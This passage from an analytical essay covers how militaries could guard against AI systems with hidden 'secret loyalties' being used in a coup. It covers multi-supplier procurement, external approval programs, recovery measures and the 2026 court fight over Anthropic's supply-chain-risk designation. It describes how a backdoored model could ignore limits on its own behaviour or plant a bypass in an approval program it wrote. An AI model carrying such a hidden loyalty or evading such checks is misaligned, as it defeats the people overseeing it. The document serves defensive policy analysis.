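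Forethought recommends that armed forces buy autonomous systems from several companies, so that no company could stage a coup by subverting its own products. Banerjee's proposal to compare the answers of different companies' models also requires more than one supplier.

The benefit depends on how the uncompromised systems behave. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10 percent chance of providing systems with a secret loyalty, and suppliers provide equal shares of the force.

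| Number of suppliers | Chance that at least one is disloyal | Chance that most of the force is disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |

Five suppliers reduce the danger more than tenfold if a coup needs most of the force, but make it about four times worse if a fifth is enough because the rest stands by, as in Davidson's example. Buying from several companies therefore protects a government only if the other systems, or human soldiers, will intervene. Forethought also points out that several weapons makers might design their products with the same company's AI, and that company could then subvert all of them. Forethought wants different AI projects to supply the systems that design the weapons and the systems that pilot them.

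Forethought also proposes limiting how much force one person can direct. One option keeps the existing hierarchy and puts junior officers in charge of small groups of machines, so a general who wanted a large force would have to go through human subordinates. The other lets large groups of machines act together but requires several people to approve their orders, with more approvers for bigger changes of objective, and possibly gives a court a veto.

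These rules are aimed mainly at open loyalty. A secretly loyal machine would follow them only until its principal told it to stop, because the limit on whom it obeys is part of its own behaviour. The limit has to be somewhere the model can't change it. Matsuoka recommends a separate program that holds the passwords and decides whether to allow each action the model proposes, because nobody can reliably tell whether a model hides a malicious rule, but an ordinary program can check whether an action is on a list of permitted ones. For a weapon, the equivalent would be a mechanism that cannot fire until two officers have entered their codes, whatever the AI does.

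Separate approval can limit what AI agents accomplish and slow them down. CaMeL, one design of this kind, completed only 67 percent of a standard set of agent tasks while keeping its security guarantee. An army that expects to fight faster than people can think will be reluctant to wait for two officers to approve an action. The approving program also must not be written by a secretly loyal model, which could leave itself a way to bypass the check.

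Recovery needs the same separation. In Matsuoka's office example, the agents must not be able to touch the backups, at least one copy must be offline, and the logs must be in storage that the model can't alter. Replacing the model is not enough if its instructions remain in shared memory or startup files, where a restored agent would pick them up again. A government trying to recover from a disloyal army would similarly need a model from another developer that is ready to install, communications that do not depend on the suspect system, and some forces that can operate without AI.

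Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. It places some hope in contracts, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own.

### The dispute over Anthropic's designation

The first serious test of that hope came in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for vendors whose products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop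 using its products, and the designation followed.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, the government argued that the company might have backdoor access to Claude after delivery and could tamper with it. By August it had dropped this argument, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic has no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but still claimed that it could not trust the company. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation for criticism and that the government had no articulable basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model.

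A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. It upheld the designation by two votes to one and found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

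The majority in effect accepted that a supplier's influence over its model's behavior can be a security risk, even when the supplier has no access to the model after delivery. Worries about secret loyalties rest on the same premise, since a loyalty would also be introduced during training. According to the legal blog Notice & Comment, judges had asked at the hearing whether the model's "black box" nature justified the label. If it did, the same reasoning would apply to the companies that replaced Anthropic.

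The ruling is not evidence that Claude or any other model has a secret loyalty, because the restrictions in dispute were in the contract, where the Pentagon could read them, and favoured no principal. The case also did not test whether the government could find a hidden loyalty. The court deferred to the defence secretary's judgement about risk, so a future government could exclude a supplier it suspected of disloyalty without having to prove the disloyalty. It could also use the suspicion as a pretext for excluding a supplier.

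The ban was also a poor defence against tampering. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary on a law firm's website, the government told the California court that a contractor under the designation could still use Claude to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not formally a subcontractor. That access would be enough for a secretly loyal coding model to tamper with the software.

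On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If that is right, the decision weakens the contractual safeguard that Forethought recommends. A company that insists on terms against a head of state misusing its AI may lose its government business, and the head of state can buy from a competitor that doesn't require such terms.
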